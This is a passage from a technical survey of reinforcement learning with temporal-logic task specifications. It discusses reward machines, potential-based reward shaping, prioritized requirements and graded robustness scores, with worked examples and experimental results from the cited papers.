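Other extensions allow richer conditions on transitions. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) adds "for all" and "there exists". In its example task, the agent must visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for every subset of yellow checkpoints visited so far, so ten checkpoints require 1,024 states. FORM needs one state and a single condition, "all yellow", which it checks against a stored list of what the agent has seen since entering that state. The machine is much smaller, but part of its memory has moved into the list, and the agent still needs to know which checkpoints remain in order to choose the next one.

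Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, published in February, replace true-or-false labels with formulas about numbers and other data. A warehouse robot's first sub-goal might be

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² and id = "H123" and weight < 10,

which means that it is within distance r of the right place, with the right object, and that the object is light enough. With ordinary labels, someone has to program a detector for each such condition. Here the designer writes only the formula. The logic is called linear temporal logic modulo theories over finite traces, where a theory, such as real arithmetic, fixes the meaning of the symbols.

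The full logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some run satisfies it. Olivieri and colleagues therefore leave out the operator that compares a variable's value now with its value at the next step. The compiler replaces each remaining first-order condition with a letter to get an ordinary temporal formula, then translates this into an automaton and a product process in the usual way. During training, a solver for the chosen theory acts as the labelling function by determining which letters are true at each step. The method allows a richer description of each step but does not make the machine's memory more powerful. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* does something similar with conditions such as x ≥ 2 and x < 3. Its results are identical to QRM's when both use the same random seed, because giving each condition a label turns its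 machines back into ordinary ones.

The numbers in the formulas also help with learning because they let the program change the goal, which hindsight experience replay (HER) requires. HER takes a run that missed its goal and adds a copy in which the goal is a place the agent did reach, so that the agent has a success to learn from. With a label such as "at the parking spot", the coordinates are hidden inside a detector, but Olivieri and colleagues' formulas contain them explicitly. Their method, CRM-HER, first copies each run for the different machine states, as in CRM, and then applies HER to every copy.

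The tests used a simulated car with continuous steering and throttle, with four tasks and 20 training runs per method. The hardest task was to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular spot at the right angle. The formula for this task lists both orders, joined with "or". With five checkpoints, it would have to list 120 orders, while a formula that followed the pattern of the book formula would need only five lines, one for each checkpoint.

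CRM alone did as well as the best methods when the car only had to reach a position after the checkpoints. It did worse than them when the car also had to park at the right angle, because the agent rarely achieved that by chance in any machine state. HER alone did better when goals were hard to find, but its results varied from task to task. Only CRM-HER learned a successful policy on the hardest task. The differences were smaller with a simulated two-jointed arm, where no method was best on all three tasks, though CRM-HER learned faster on two of them.

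## Shaping with potentials over task progress

The reward machine for the book task gives a reward of 1 when the book is finished and 0 before that. Sharing experience between machine states helps little if the agent never gets near the end of the task. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards in a form that the agent can't exploit the way it can exploit hand-written bonuses.

### Why the added rewards cancel

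A potential Φ gives each state a number. When the agent moves from s to s′, the program adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The state can be a pair ⟨s, u⟩ from the product process, so the potential may depend on progress through the task as well as on position. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses.

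The reason appears when the shaping rewards of a whole run are added up. Over N steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starts from the same s₀, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and keeps their ranking.

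Suppose Φ is 1 on the cane square and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The agent that kept stepping off that square and back on now receives −1 for stepping off and 0.99 for stepping on, so a lap that earned 1 under the hand-written bonus now loses 0.01.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any transformation other than potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. When γ = 1, if the added rewards sum to zero around every loop of states, the total between two states is the same by any path, and those totals define a potential. If some loop has a nonzero sum, there is an environment in which that gain or loss outweighs the true reward. A compiler builds the reward without access to the transition probabilities, so it can't rule out that environment.

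Other forms of shaping can also be safe if they have extra structure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes one called generalized reward matching, which gives bonuses during a run and subtracts them all before it ends. ELLA subtracted them only in successful runs, so failed runs could earn more reward than successful ones.

### What happens when a run ends

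In a task that ends, the remainder γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and it depends on the policy because the policy affects where the run ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Apart from the preceding state's potential, which is the same for both, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, it therefore prefers the first state, even though the second has the higher reward.

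Grześ earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step. That only moves the problem back one state, because the remainder becomes γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}). Setting the potential to zero in whichever state a run ends, even if it ends because time is up, solves the problem. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

For the book task, this means a potential of zero for a finished book, for a run that ends in lava, and for one that reaches its 1,000th step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the theorem requires all final states to have the same potential. Giving lava a lower potential than the finished book would violate this requirement and amount to a hand-written penalty that the designer would have to tune.

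The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policies for the original reward, but those policies may not be the best ones for the specification. In the first section's example, the short route beside the lava returned 0.60 and the safe detour 0.55. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from both, so the agent still takes the short route. With γ = 1 and a step limit, the shaped return is the satisfaction probability minus Φ(s₀), so the agent prefers the detour while still receiving intermediate rewards from shaping.

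### Computing the potential from the machine

Camacho and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a tiny decision process of its own. Its states are the machine states, and its "actions" are the sets of labels that might come true next. The method, value iteration, starts with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeats

v(u) ← max over σ of [δ_r(u, σ) + γ·v(δ_u(u, σ))]

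until nothing changes. The result, v*(u), is the return of an imaginary agent that can make any event happen in a single step.

In the book task, finishing from state (2, 2) takes one event and is worth 1. Each additional event multiplies the value by γ, so with γ = 0.9 a state's value is 0.9 to the power of (remaining events − 1). Setting Φ = v* gives these numbers:

| Events left | Machine states | Potential | Reward for an idle step |
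|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 0) | 0.6561 | −0.0656 |
| 4 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.729 | −0.0729 |
| 3 | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | 0.81 | −0.081 |
| 2 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 1 | −0.1 |

A step that makes progress earns zero reward. Visiting the cane from the start, for example, gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.6561 = 0. Finishing the book also nets zero, because the agent receives 1 and gives up a potential of 1. An agent that completed an event at every step would therefore collect no reward, while a real agent is penalized for each step spent walking. An agent that touches lava loses its whole potential, which ranges from 0.6561 at the start to 1 when only the table is left.

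The growing penalty for idling as the task advances doesn't discourage progress, because the agent's total shaped return differs from the original return by 0.6561 whatever the agent does.

These values assume that only one event can happen per step, which is true in CraftWorld if every station has its own square. The algorithm Camacho and colleagues describe doesn't make this assumption and considers every set of labels. If all five labels come true in the same step, the formula for the book task is satisfied immediately, so value iteration gives every unfinished state a value of 1. The shaping reward is then −0.1 for every step that doesn't end the run, whether or not the agent makes progress. The best policy stays the same, but the shaping reward no longer guides the agent toward it.

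### The sign of the potential

Camacho and colleagues use the opposite sign, Φ = −v*, as do Toro Icarte and colleagues. In their coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 afterwards, and 0 at the end. With these potentials, an idle step earns 0.09 before the coffee and 0.1 after it, fetching the coffee earns 0, and delivering it earns 2 instead of 1. Stepping on a decoration, which ends the run in failure, earns 0.9 before the coffee and 1 after it.

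The shaped reward of 1 for breaking a decoration doesn't make breaking one better than idling. An agent that has coffee and idles forever collects 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, the same total as one that breaks a decoration immediately. Both are worth 0 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, delivering the coffee at the next step is worth 2, exactly 1 more than either.

Φ = v* and Φ = −v* both preserve the optimal policies, but they guide a new learner differently. Bahrpeyma recounts Wiewiora's 2003 result that tabular Q-learning with a potential Φ makes the same updates as Q-learning without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). States closer to completion therefore start with higher estimates under Φ = v* and lower ones under Φ = −v*. If all its estimates begin at 0, an agent shaped with Φ = −v* would receive positive rewards for its first idle steps and tend to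 repeat them. With Φ = v*, those rewards would be negative, and the agent would try something else. Camacho and colleagues explain the minus sign as encouragement to move towards completion, and in the coffee task the reward for waiting does rise slightly after the agent gets the coffee. Still, the positive sign seems the better choice for guiding a new learner.

Later experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues started all grid-world estimates at 2, which makes untried actions attractive under either sign. More recently, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses potentials that rise towards the accepting state. Its agent can't be sure which machine state it is in, so it averages the states' potentials, weighted by the probability it assigns to each state. If it assigns 80% probability to having visited the cane and 20% to being at the start of the book task,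 its potential is 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.71.

### Where the hints helped

In 2019, Camacho and colleagues added shaping to QRM and ran each method 30 times in three environments. Shaping clearly sped up learning in the office and in the crafting grid, where the agent stored its values in tables. It did not help in the game of coloured balls, which needed neural networks.

The later experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues showed much the same pattern. Shaping improved both ordinary Q-learning and CRM in the two grid worlds, but it made the researchers' hierarchical method perform worse in the office grid world, and they were not certain why. When agents learned all ten coloured-ball tasks together, shaping lowered the performance of every method.

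The theorem concerns the optimal policies, not how fast an algorithm finds them, so none of this contradicts it. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't generally carry over to neural networks, because changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others. Bahrpeyma cites work by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with deep networks, although in theory it should make no difference. He also cites Gupta and colleagues, who found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired learning.

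Another weakness of potentials taken from the machine alone is that they don't depend on the agent's position on the map. At the start of the book task, a step towards the cane and a step away from it both incur a penalty of 0.0656, so the agent learns that an event was useful only after it happens.

### Adding potentials across levels

Potentials for different levels of a nested task can simply be added together. If Φ₁, …, Φₙ are potentials on the same combined states, then

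Σᵢ [γΦᵢ(x′) − Φᵢ(x)] = γ·[Σᵢ Φᵢ(x′)] − [Σᵢ Φᵢ(x)],

where x is a combined state ⟨s, u⟩. The right-hand side has the form F again, with the sum as its potential. A designer can therefore write one hint for the whole book, another for paper and another for leather, without checking how their sizes fit together. Hand-written bonuses had to grow by a factor of three or more per level in the earlier example, but potentials need no such rule to keep the best policy the same. A badly chosen size can still slow learning down.

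Ng, Harada and Russell describe potentials based on distance as well as on sub-goals, but the machine's potentials don't include distance. Suppose the designer adds to them −0.01 times the distance to the nearest station that would count as progress. With γ = 1, each step closer earns 0.01. When the agent reaches the cane, the nearest useful station may then be eight steps away, and the agent loses 0.08 at once. The designer has to keep this penalty, even though it looks unfair, because without it the shaping reward becomes an ordinary bonus for walking towards stations.

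All levels must also use the original task's discount factor. When a sub-task ends, the program must subtract its remaining potential from the agent's reward. Suppose the paper sub-task has its own potential, which is 0.5 once the agent has the cane, and the program stops counting it when the sheet is finished. The agent should lose 0.5 at that moment. Otherwise, it keeps the 0.5, and if the task lets it start a new sheet, it can collect the bonus repeatedly. If a sub-task has its own learner, shaping inside it also raises the question of what information that learner has about the task that called it.

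### A stack of coarser models

A designer can also get potentials that take account of the map from a simplified version of the environment. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, arrange several such models in a stack. M₀ is the real environment, M₁ is a coarser model of it, M₂ is coarser still, and so on. A function ϕᵢ maps each state of Mᵢ to a state of Mᵢ₊₁, for example from a square to the room that contains it. The agent solves the coarsest model first. Its solution then supplies the potential for the next model down:

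Φ(s) = V*ᵢ₊₁(ϕᵢ(s)),

where V*ᵢ₊₁ is the optimal value in the coarser model. The actions of the two models needn't correspond. A coarse action might be "leave the room" while the real agent can only move and turn.

Value iteration on the reward machine is the simplest case of the same idea. It treats the machine as a coarse model in which every event takes one step. For the book task, a designer could use a map of rooms and doors as a model of intermediate detail. At the start of the task, a room next to the cane would then have a higher value than one several doors away, so the agent would get some guidance before it reached any station.

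Cipollone and colleagues deliberately break the rule that final states must have zero potential. Under that rule, if the only reward is for reaching the goal, every failed run has a shaped return of −Φ(s₀). An agent that made both products and ran out of time gets the same return as one that never left its starting square. They keep the final potentials so that near misses score higher, knowing that this can change the best policy.

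To recover the right policy, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the original reward and produces the final policy. The first learner's bias affects which actions the agent tries, but not the second learner's estimates. They prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy at every level of the stack. The proof requires that every action keep some chance of being tried and that the algorithm be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions another policy chose, as Q-learning can.

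A poor coarse model therefore slows learning, but the agent still learns a correct policy in the long run. The method works best when all of a region's entrances have nearly the same true value. Rooms joined by a single door meet this condition exactly. A room with two entrances would not meet it if lava lay between one of them and the cane. The coarse model would give both entrances the same value even though their true values differ.

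### HPRS and requirements in order of priority

The potentials so far measure progress through a single task. In *HPRS*, the journal version of their method for ranked requirements, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) build a potential from three classes of requirement. Safety requirements must hold at every step. Each task has one target, which the agent must reach and, in some tasks, hold. Comfort requirements should hold as often as possible, but never at the expense of safety or the target. For a self-driving car, safety means not hitting the walls, the target is a full lap, and comfort covers five requirements on lane position, speed, steering and smooth control.

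Each requirement is a condition f(s) ≥ 0 and gets a score between 0 and 1. A safety score is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Target and comfort scores fall gradually, from 1 when the condition holds to 0 at the worst possible violation. With r(φ, s) for the score of requirement φ, the potential is

Ψ(s) = Σ_φ [product of r(φ′, s) over all φ′ more important than φ] · r(φ, s).

For the car, with S for the safety score, T for the share of the lap completed and C₁ to C₅ for comfort, this is

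Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅).

A comfortable, safe car halfway round has Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. A crash makes S zero, which reduces Ψ to zero. Comfort adds more to Ψ as the lap nears completion. Although the potential multiplies scores from different classes instead of adding separate hints, the theorem still applies because the potential can be any function of the state.

Berducci and colleagues claim that the optimal policy with shaping is also optimal under the sparse base reward alone, which is 1 when the target condition holds and 0 otherwise. Safety affects this base reward only because a violation ends the run, and comfort is not part of it. If the guarantee held exactly, the comfort requirements could at most help the agent choose between policies equally good at reaching the target.

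Their experiments probably fall outside the guarantee. The proof covers γ = 1, with a shaping reward of Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), but they trained with γ = 0.99, which leaves an uncancelled 0.01·Ψ(s′) at every step. A car that keeps Ψ at 4 for 100 steps gains a discounted total of about 2.5 from this term, compared with 1 for completing the lap. The proof also doesn't set final potentials to zero. If they stay in place, then even with γ = 1, a car that drives comfortably but runs out of time after 80% of the lap gets 1 + 0.8 + 4 = 5.8, while a car that finishes with comfort scores adding up to 2.5 gets 1 + 1 + 2.5 plus the base reward of 1, or 5.5.

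The reward worked well, whether or not the theorem applies to it. Berducci and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robot tasks against the rewards experts designed for each environment and against a plain sum of the requirement scores. The table gives the percentage of 500 test runs per task that stayed safe and reached the target.

| Task | HPRS | Experts' reward | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
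| Balance a pole on a cart, with an obstacle | 87 | 78 | 90 |
| Land a spacecraft, with an obstacle | 91 | 72 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 96 | 99 | 40 |
| Two-legged walker, holes and obstacles | 85 | 29 | 3 |
| Drive a lap | 73 | 74 | 69 |
| Follow another car | 99 | 97 | 73 |
| Four-legged robot | 90 | 96 | 73 |
| Humanoid robot | 74 | 99 | 0 |

The equal-weight sum did well on the first two tasks but very badly on some of the harder ones. HPRS did much better than the experts on rough ground and much worse on the humanoid. Berducci and colleagues say HPRS is within 5% of the best method on every task, but this is true only of a combined score that also counts comfort.

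They also trained agents without the comfort requirements. In the driving task, adding these requirements raised the share of steps below the maximum speed from 36% to 99% and the share with smooth control from 32% to 70%, but lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. The car drove more slowly, although a discounted reward for finishing the lap favours speed. This suggests that the comfort terms changed the agent's objective as well as how fast it learned. The theorem doesn't describe such a change, though it helps a designer who wants a comfortable ride.

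Finally, the team transferred driving policies from the simulator to real one-tenth-scale cars. One completed a lap of a narrow track and another followed a leading car, but these were demonstrations, and the team did not measure success rates.

HPRS ranks requirements but doesn't nest them. It accepts only one target, so a designer would have to reduce the book task to a single measure of progress, perhaps the share of the five events completed according to a reward machine. Berducci and colleagues say that the method needs signals that change smoothly, and that they tested it with at most seven requirements.

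### Shaping the reward or replacing it

Many methods described as shaping adjust the reward during training, but the theorem applies directly only to additive shaping. Bahrpeyma sorts the methods by what happens to the original reward. In additive shaping, the agent receives the original reward plus an extra term. In reward replacement, it receives a different reward instead. Other methods reassign existing reward to different steps or goals, as hindsight experience replay does when it changes the goal of a stored run. A last group leaves the reward unchanged and guides the agent by other means.

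The potentials in the table for the book task stay fixed during training. The agent's potential rises with every event because the agent moves to a different machine state, which may make the potential function look as if it is changing. Bahrpeyma therefore counts potentials from temporal logic as ordinary static shaping on a larger state space, where the original theorem is enough.

If the numbers themselves change, the two halves of F must use matching versions. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policies stay the same if the shaping reward at step k is

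γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

again with bounded potentials and a fixed value at the end. Suppose a designer wants to fade the hints out and simply multiplies F by a shrinking weight. With γ = 1, an agent that raises its potential by 1 at full weight and gives it back at half weight keeps 0.5 that it should have lost. The weight has to go inside the potential, so that the agent also pays for the drop in weight.

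It is easy to miss that a shaping method changes the optimal policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a potential by learning the potential as a value function during training. According to Bahrpeyma, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the optimal policy, and that correcting it removed much of the benefit.

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Kwon and colleagues, starts from a temporal-logic specification, but Bahrpeyma classes its method as replacement. The agent's reward comes from progress through the specification's automaton, and the method revises that reward whenever the measured success rate falls below a threshold. Kwon and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the revised reward eventually achieves the best possible task progression, which can differ from the best chance of completing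 the task.

The earlier fork example shows how much the two can differ. If progression means the average share of events completed, the safe branch with its four stations scores 0.8, and the dangerous branch, which the agent survives one time in ten, scores 0.1. But the safe branch has no table, so the agent can never make a book there. An agent trained with γ = 1 on the original reward and a correctly paired potential would still prefer the dangerous branch, because only that branch can satisfy the specification.

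## Passing graded scores up through nested operators

Potentials taken from the machine rise only when an event happens, so they don't help an agent find the cane. A graded score can reward the agent for getting closer to it. The score is a real number that measures how nearly or how strongly a run meets a specification. The designer supplies a scoring function for each basic condition, and fixed rules combine the scores at every operator.

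### The rules for each operator

Jothimurugan and colleagues score the basic conditions by distance. The score for "reach x" is 1 − d, where d is the agent's distance from x, and the score for "avoid O" is the agent's distance from the region O. A condition holds when its score is positive, so the agent has reached x once d is less than 1.

| Operator | Score of a run |
|---|---|
| eventually b | the highest score of b at any step |
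| always b | the lowest score of b at any step |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the higher of the two scores |
| φ₁ then φ₂ | cut the run in two, take the lower of φ₁'s score on the first part and φ₂'s score on the rest, and use the cut that makes this highest |

The lower of two numbers is positive exactly when both are positive, just as "and" is true exactly when both parts are true. The other rules match their operators in the same way, so the score of a whole formula is positive exactly when the run satisfies it, a property called soundness.

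For example, suppose that an agent on the book task has already made paper and is walking along a corridor. The table is on square 0, the hide on square 3 and the tannery on square 9. The agent passes the table, reaches the hide at step 24, and continues at one square per step, so it is on square 7 at step 28. The specification is "(paper and leather) then table". Paper scores 1, which is the highest score a station can give, so "paper and leather" has the same score as leather. The possible cuts are:

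| Cut after step | Leather, up to the cut | Table, after the cut | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 26 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| 27 | −2 | −6 | −6 |

At step 25 the agent is on square 4, five squares from the tannery, so leather scores 1 − 5 = −4. After that, the closest it gets to the table is also five squares, at step 26. Earlier cuts score lower, so the book scores −4. If the closest the agent has come to the lava is two squares, the ban on lava scores 2, and the whole task scores min(−4, 2) = −4.

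### How the minimum hides progress

The agent reaches the tannery at step 30 and turns back. Ignoring the time it takes to turn, it is on square 5 at step 34 and on square 4 at step 35. The score of the whole task stays at −4 from step 26 to step 34, even though the agent finishes the leather during that time, and rises to −3 only at step 35. The table is the lowest-scoring part throughout, and the agent has to walk away from it to make progress on anything else.

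Small changes to any part other than the lowest-scoring one leave the total unchanged, so a learner gets no signal from them. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) calls this masking. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) describes the same difficulty in the search for inputs that make a system break its specification. Nesting makes the problem worse, because the score of a long run can depend on a single moment. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the example formula requires that, for every time from 0 to 10, a signal be at least 0 at some point 1 to 3 time units later. Lowering the signal at one critical time reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54.

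Other scoring rules let every part affect the combined score. The 2019 falsification paper combines two positive scores x and y into 1/(1/x + 1/y). Scores of 1 and 1 give 0.5, and scores of 1 and 4 give 0.8, but the minimum is 1 in both cases. The paper adds that this rule is not always better. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) compares the minimum with a score based on averages. Two failing runs both score −2 under the minimum, but they score −0.35 and −0.61 under the average because more of the first run went well.

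According to the CaTL+ paper, smooth approximations of the minimum remove masking but lose soundness, meaning that a positive score no longer coincides exactly with satisfaction. The paper proposes an exponential formula that removes masking and remains sound.

### SPECTRL's task monitor

Jothimurugan and colleagues' compiler, SPECTRL, accepts specifications made from four constructs:

- achieve b
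- φ ensuring b
- φ₁; φ₂
- φ₁ or φ₂

"Achieve" means "eventually", "ensuring" adds a condition that must hold throughout, and the semicolon means "then". Their example of a robot that must reach q and then p, with an obstacle O to avoid and a limited supply of fuel, becomes:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0).

The score of a complete run uses the best cut, which is known only after the run ends, but the policy needs a record of its progress during the run. SPECTRL therefore compiles the specification into a task monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store real numbers. The monitor for the robot has four states and four registers. Two registers store the scores for q and p, each recorded when the monitor counts that goal as reached. The other two store the smallest distance to the obstacle and the lowest fuel level so far. When the monitor reaches its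 final state, the reward is the minimum of the four registers.

Several steps may count as reaching q. A robot 0.9 away from q could store a score of 0.1 and head for p, or first move closer and store 0.8. SPECTRL leaves this choice to the policy, which outputs a monitor transition along with each movement. The choice replaces the best cut in the rule for "then". Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the specification exactly when some sequence of these choices gives it a positive reward.

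A run that ends before the monitor's final state gets a reward of −∞, which says nothing about how far it got. SPECTRL replaces this with a shaped reward:

R_s = max α + 2C_u·(d − D) + C_ℓ.

The term α is the score of the best available transition to another monitor state, so it measures how close the agent is to the next stage. The maximum covers the steps since the agent entered its last monitor state. The number d is the length of the longest path from the monitor's initial state to that last state, and D is the largest value of d over all states. C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α, and C_ℓ is a lower bound on the reward of a finished run. Finished runs keep their original reward.

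Suppose D = 3, C_u = 20 and C_ℓ = 0. A run that almost leaves the initial state, with α = 0, gets 0 + 40 × (0 − 3) = −120. A run that gets one stage further but stays well short of the next, with α = −2, gets −2 + 40 × (1 − 3) = −82. Because of the factor 2C_u, closeness within a stage can never outweigh reaching a later stage. Unlike the minimum over the whole task, this reward gives credit for finished stages.

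The 2019 experiments used a simulated robot moving in two dimensions, with random noise added to every move and 40 steps per episode. There were seven specifications, the longest of which required the robot to visit five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. SPECTRL learned policies with a success rate of at least 97% on every task, but on the two longest tasks, one training run in five failed to get close to 100%.

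The baselines were a method that uses the graded score of the whole run as its reward, and the constrained cross-entropy method, which handles a goal and constraints separately. The graded-score method did about as well as SPECTRL on three of the simpler tasks, at least in some training runs, though it was slower on two of them. Both baselines did poorly on tasks with three or more points in sequence. In one such task, the right move at (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10), but neither baseline's policy had memory. Their failure is therefore evidence that the monitor helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shaping. SPECTRL without shaping is a better comparison for measuring that effect because it keeps the monitor. This version could learn only if it happened to try a policy that reached the monitor's final state, a limitation that matters most on the long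 sequences.

### Why preserving the order of runs is not enough

SPECTRL's shaping guarantees that if one run has a higher reward than another before shaping, it also has a higher reward afterwards. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, each deterministic policy produces a single run, so ranking runs correctly also ranks policies correctly. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy only for deterministic environments, but report that it also works well in practice in stochastic ones.

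When there is chance, a policy produces many possible runs and the agent maximises their average reward. Suppose success scores 10, near-success 9 and early failure 0, which is the right order. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails early. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise nearly succeeds. Their average scores are

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- B: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5.

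An agent that maximises the score chooses B, although A is more likely to satisfy the specification.

SPECTRL's formula can cause the same reversal. With the bounds from the previous example, let a finished run score 1. A run that fails one stage from the end with α = 0 scores −40, and one that fails in the initial state scores −120. Policy A then averages −47.4 and policy B averages −19.5. Under the unshaped reward, both policies average −∞ because each leaves some runs unfinished. Potential-based shaping avoids this reversal because it changes every policy's average return by the same amount.

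Similar issues arise with signal temporal logic (STL), which describes real-valued signals and puts time limits on "eventually" and "always". Its graded score is usually called robustness. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) proves that maximising expected robustness also maximises the satisfaction probability, but only for a special class of systems. The paper also points out that when no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, but robustness is still higher for the policies that come closest.

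*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) compares the two objectives on a task where an agent had to keep visiting two regions, each at least once in every window of two time units. After 2,000 training episodes, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of test runs, compared with 73.2% for the agent trained on a yes-or-no signal. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to partial credit, because the yes-or-no signal gives a near miss the same reward as a bad failure. The result mostly reflects early learning, since the learning rate fell below 0.01 within the first 100 episodes and later episodes changed the estimates very little.

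The comparison also depends on an approximation that confuses order with expectation. Q-learning needs a sum of rewards, but robustness is a maximum or minimum over time. Aksaray and colleagues approximate the maximum by

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β)·log(e^{βx₁} + … + e^{βxₙ}),

with a similar formula for the minimum, and then drop the logarithm because it preserves order. It does so for single runs, but not for averages over runs. With the yes-or-no signal and an "always" formula, what remains is almost exactly a penalty of 1 for every step at which the inner condition fails. Suppose one policy fails at ten steps in 20% of its runs and is otherwise perfect, while another fails at exactly one step in every run. Their average penalties are 2 and 1, so the agent prefers the second policy, which never satisfies the formula. The first satisfies it 80% of the time.

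### Time limits and stored history

When STL operators are nested, the agent needs to remember more. For "reach the region within T steps", it is enough to know the agent's position, the time left and whether it has already been there. For "within T steps, enter the region and stay for τ steps", the agent also needs to know how long it has been inside. Aksaray and colleagues handle this by storing recent states. The number of time units a formula covers, its horizon, follows a simple rule:

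horizon of "eventually within [a, b], φ" = b + horizon of φ,

and the same holds for "always". For example, "at every time in the first 7 minutes, visit A and B within the next 3" has a horizon of 10 minutes, and its inner part has a horizon of 3. Their method has to store a history as long as the inner part. In their experiment on 16 squares, three-step histories already gave 676 states. Another nested operator makes the history longer by its own time limit, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with length.

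*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) stores one counter, or flag, for each inner formula instead of the full history. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also uses flags, and avoids the problem with averages by defining rewards so that their expected total equals the probability of satisfying the specification. Both methods allow only limited nesting.

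Another option is to use STL only for short events. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) let a formula such as "the car has kept a safe distance for the last few seconds" trigger a transition in an ordinary reward machine. Their software computes an interval that must contain the formula's final score, whatever happens next. They recommend short formulas for events because, when a formula covers a whole episode, its score partway through is little help in predicting whether the run will satisfy it.

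### Reward machines with clocks

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, August 2026) covers the full logic by storing clock readings instead of past states. Its compiler turns a formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton, whose transitions can check and reset the clock. At an "or" branch, the agent chooses one continuation, much as in SPECTRL. At an "and" branch, the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed, each with its own clock reading.

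The example formula requires the agent to reach a region eventually and, from then on, to return within one time unit whenever it leaves. An observation outside the region starts a copy with its clock at zero. This copy succeeds if the agent returns in time and otherwise fails permanently. Meanwhile, the main branch keeps checking for later departures.

The reward machine keeps a list of these copies and their clock readings. It gives each copy a share of a total weight of 1, and an "and" branch divides a copy's share equally among its successors. The reward at each step is a constant r times the total weight of the copies in accepting locations, which are the automaton's counterpart of accepting states. Adding the list to the agent's state makes the rewards Markovian.

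Distances affect the reward through simulated noise in the observations. In a worked example, the region runs from 3 to 5 and r is 0.1. When the agent is at 3.1, the machine treats it as inside with probability 0.6. Half of the remaining 0.4 returns to the main branch, and half goes to a new copy with its clock at zero. The main branch now has a weight of 0.8, so the reward is 0.8r, or 0.08. At the next step, half of the new copy's 0.2 counts as back in the region. The other 0.1 has still not returned when the clock reaches 1.2, and the machine then counts it as a permanent failure.

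Bozkurt and colleagues deliberately avoid maximising expected robustness, because a policy could do well by scoring very highly on a few runs while often breaking the specification. They use robustness only to evaluate policies. (Their definition gives the score for "and" as a maximum, which is a misprint for minimum.)

They prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the highest possible, satisfies the formula with probability 1. The result does not cover policies with lower returns, and a return of exactly 1 requires full reward from the first step. In a task like "eventually reach the target", the agent gets no reward until it reaches the target, so no policy can earn a return of 1 if the agent starts elsewhere.

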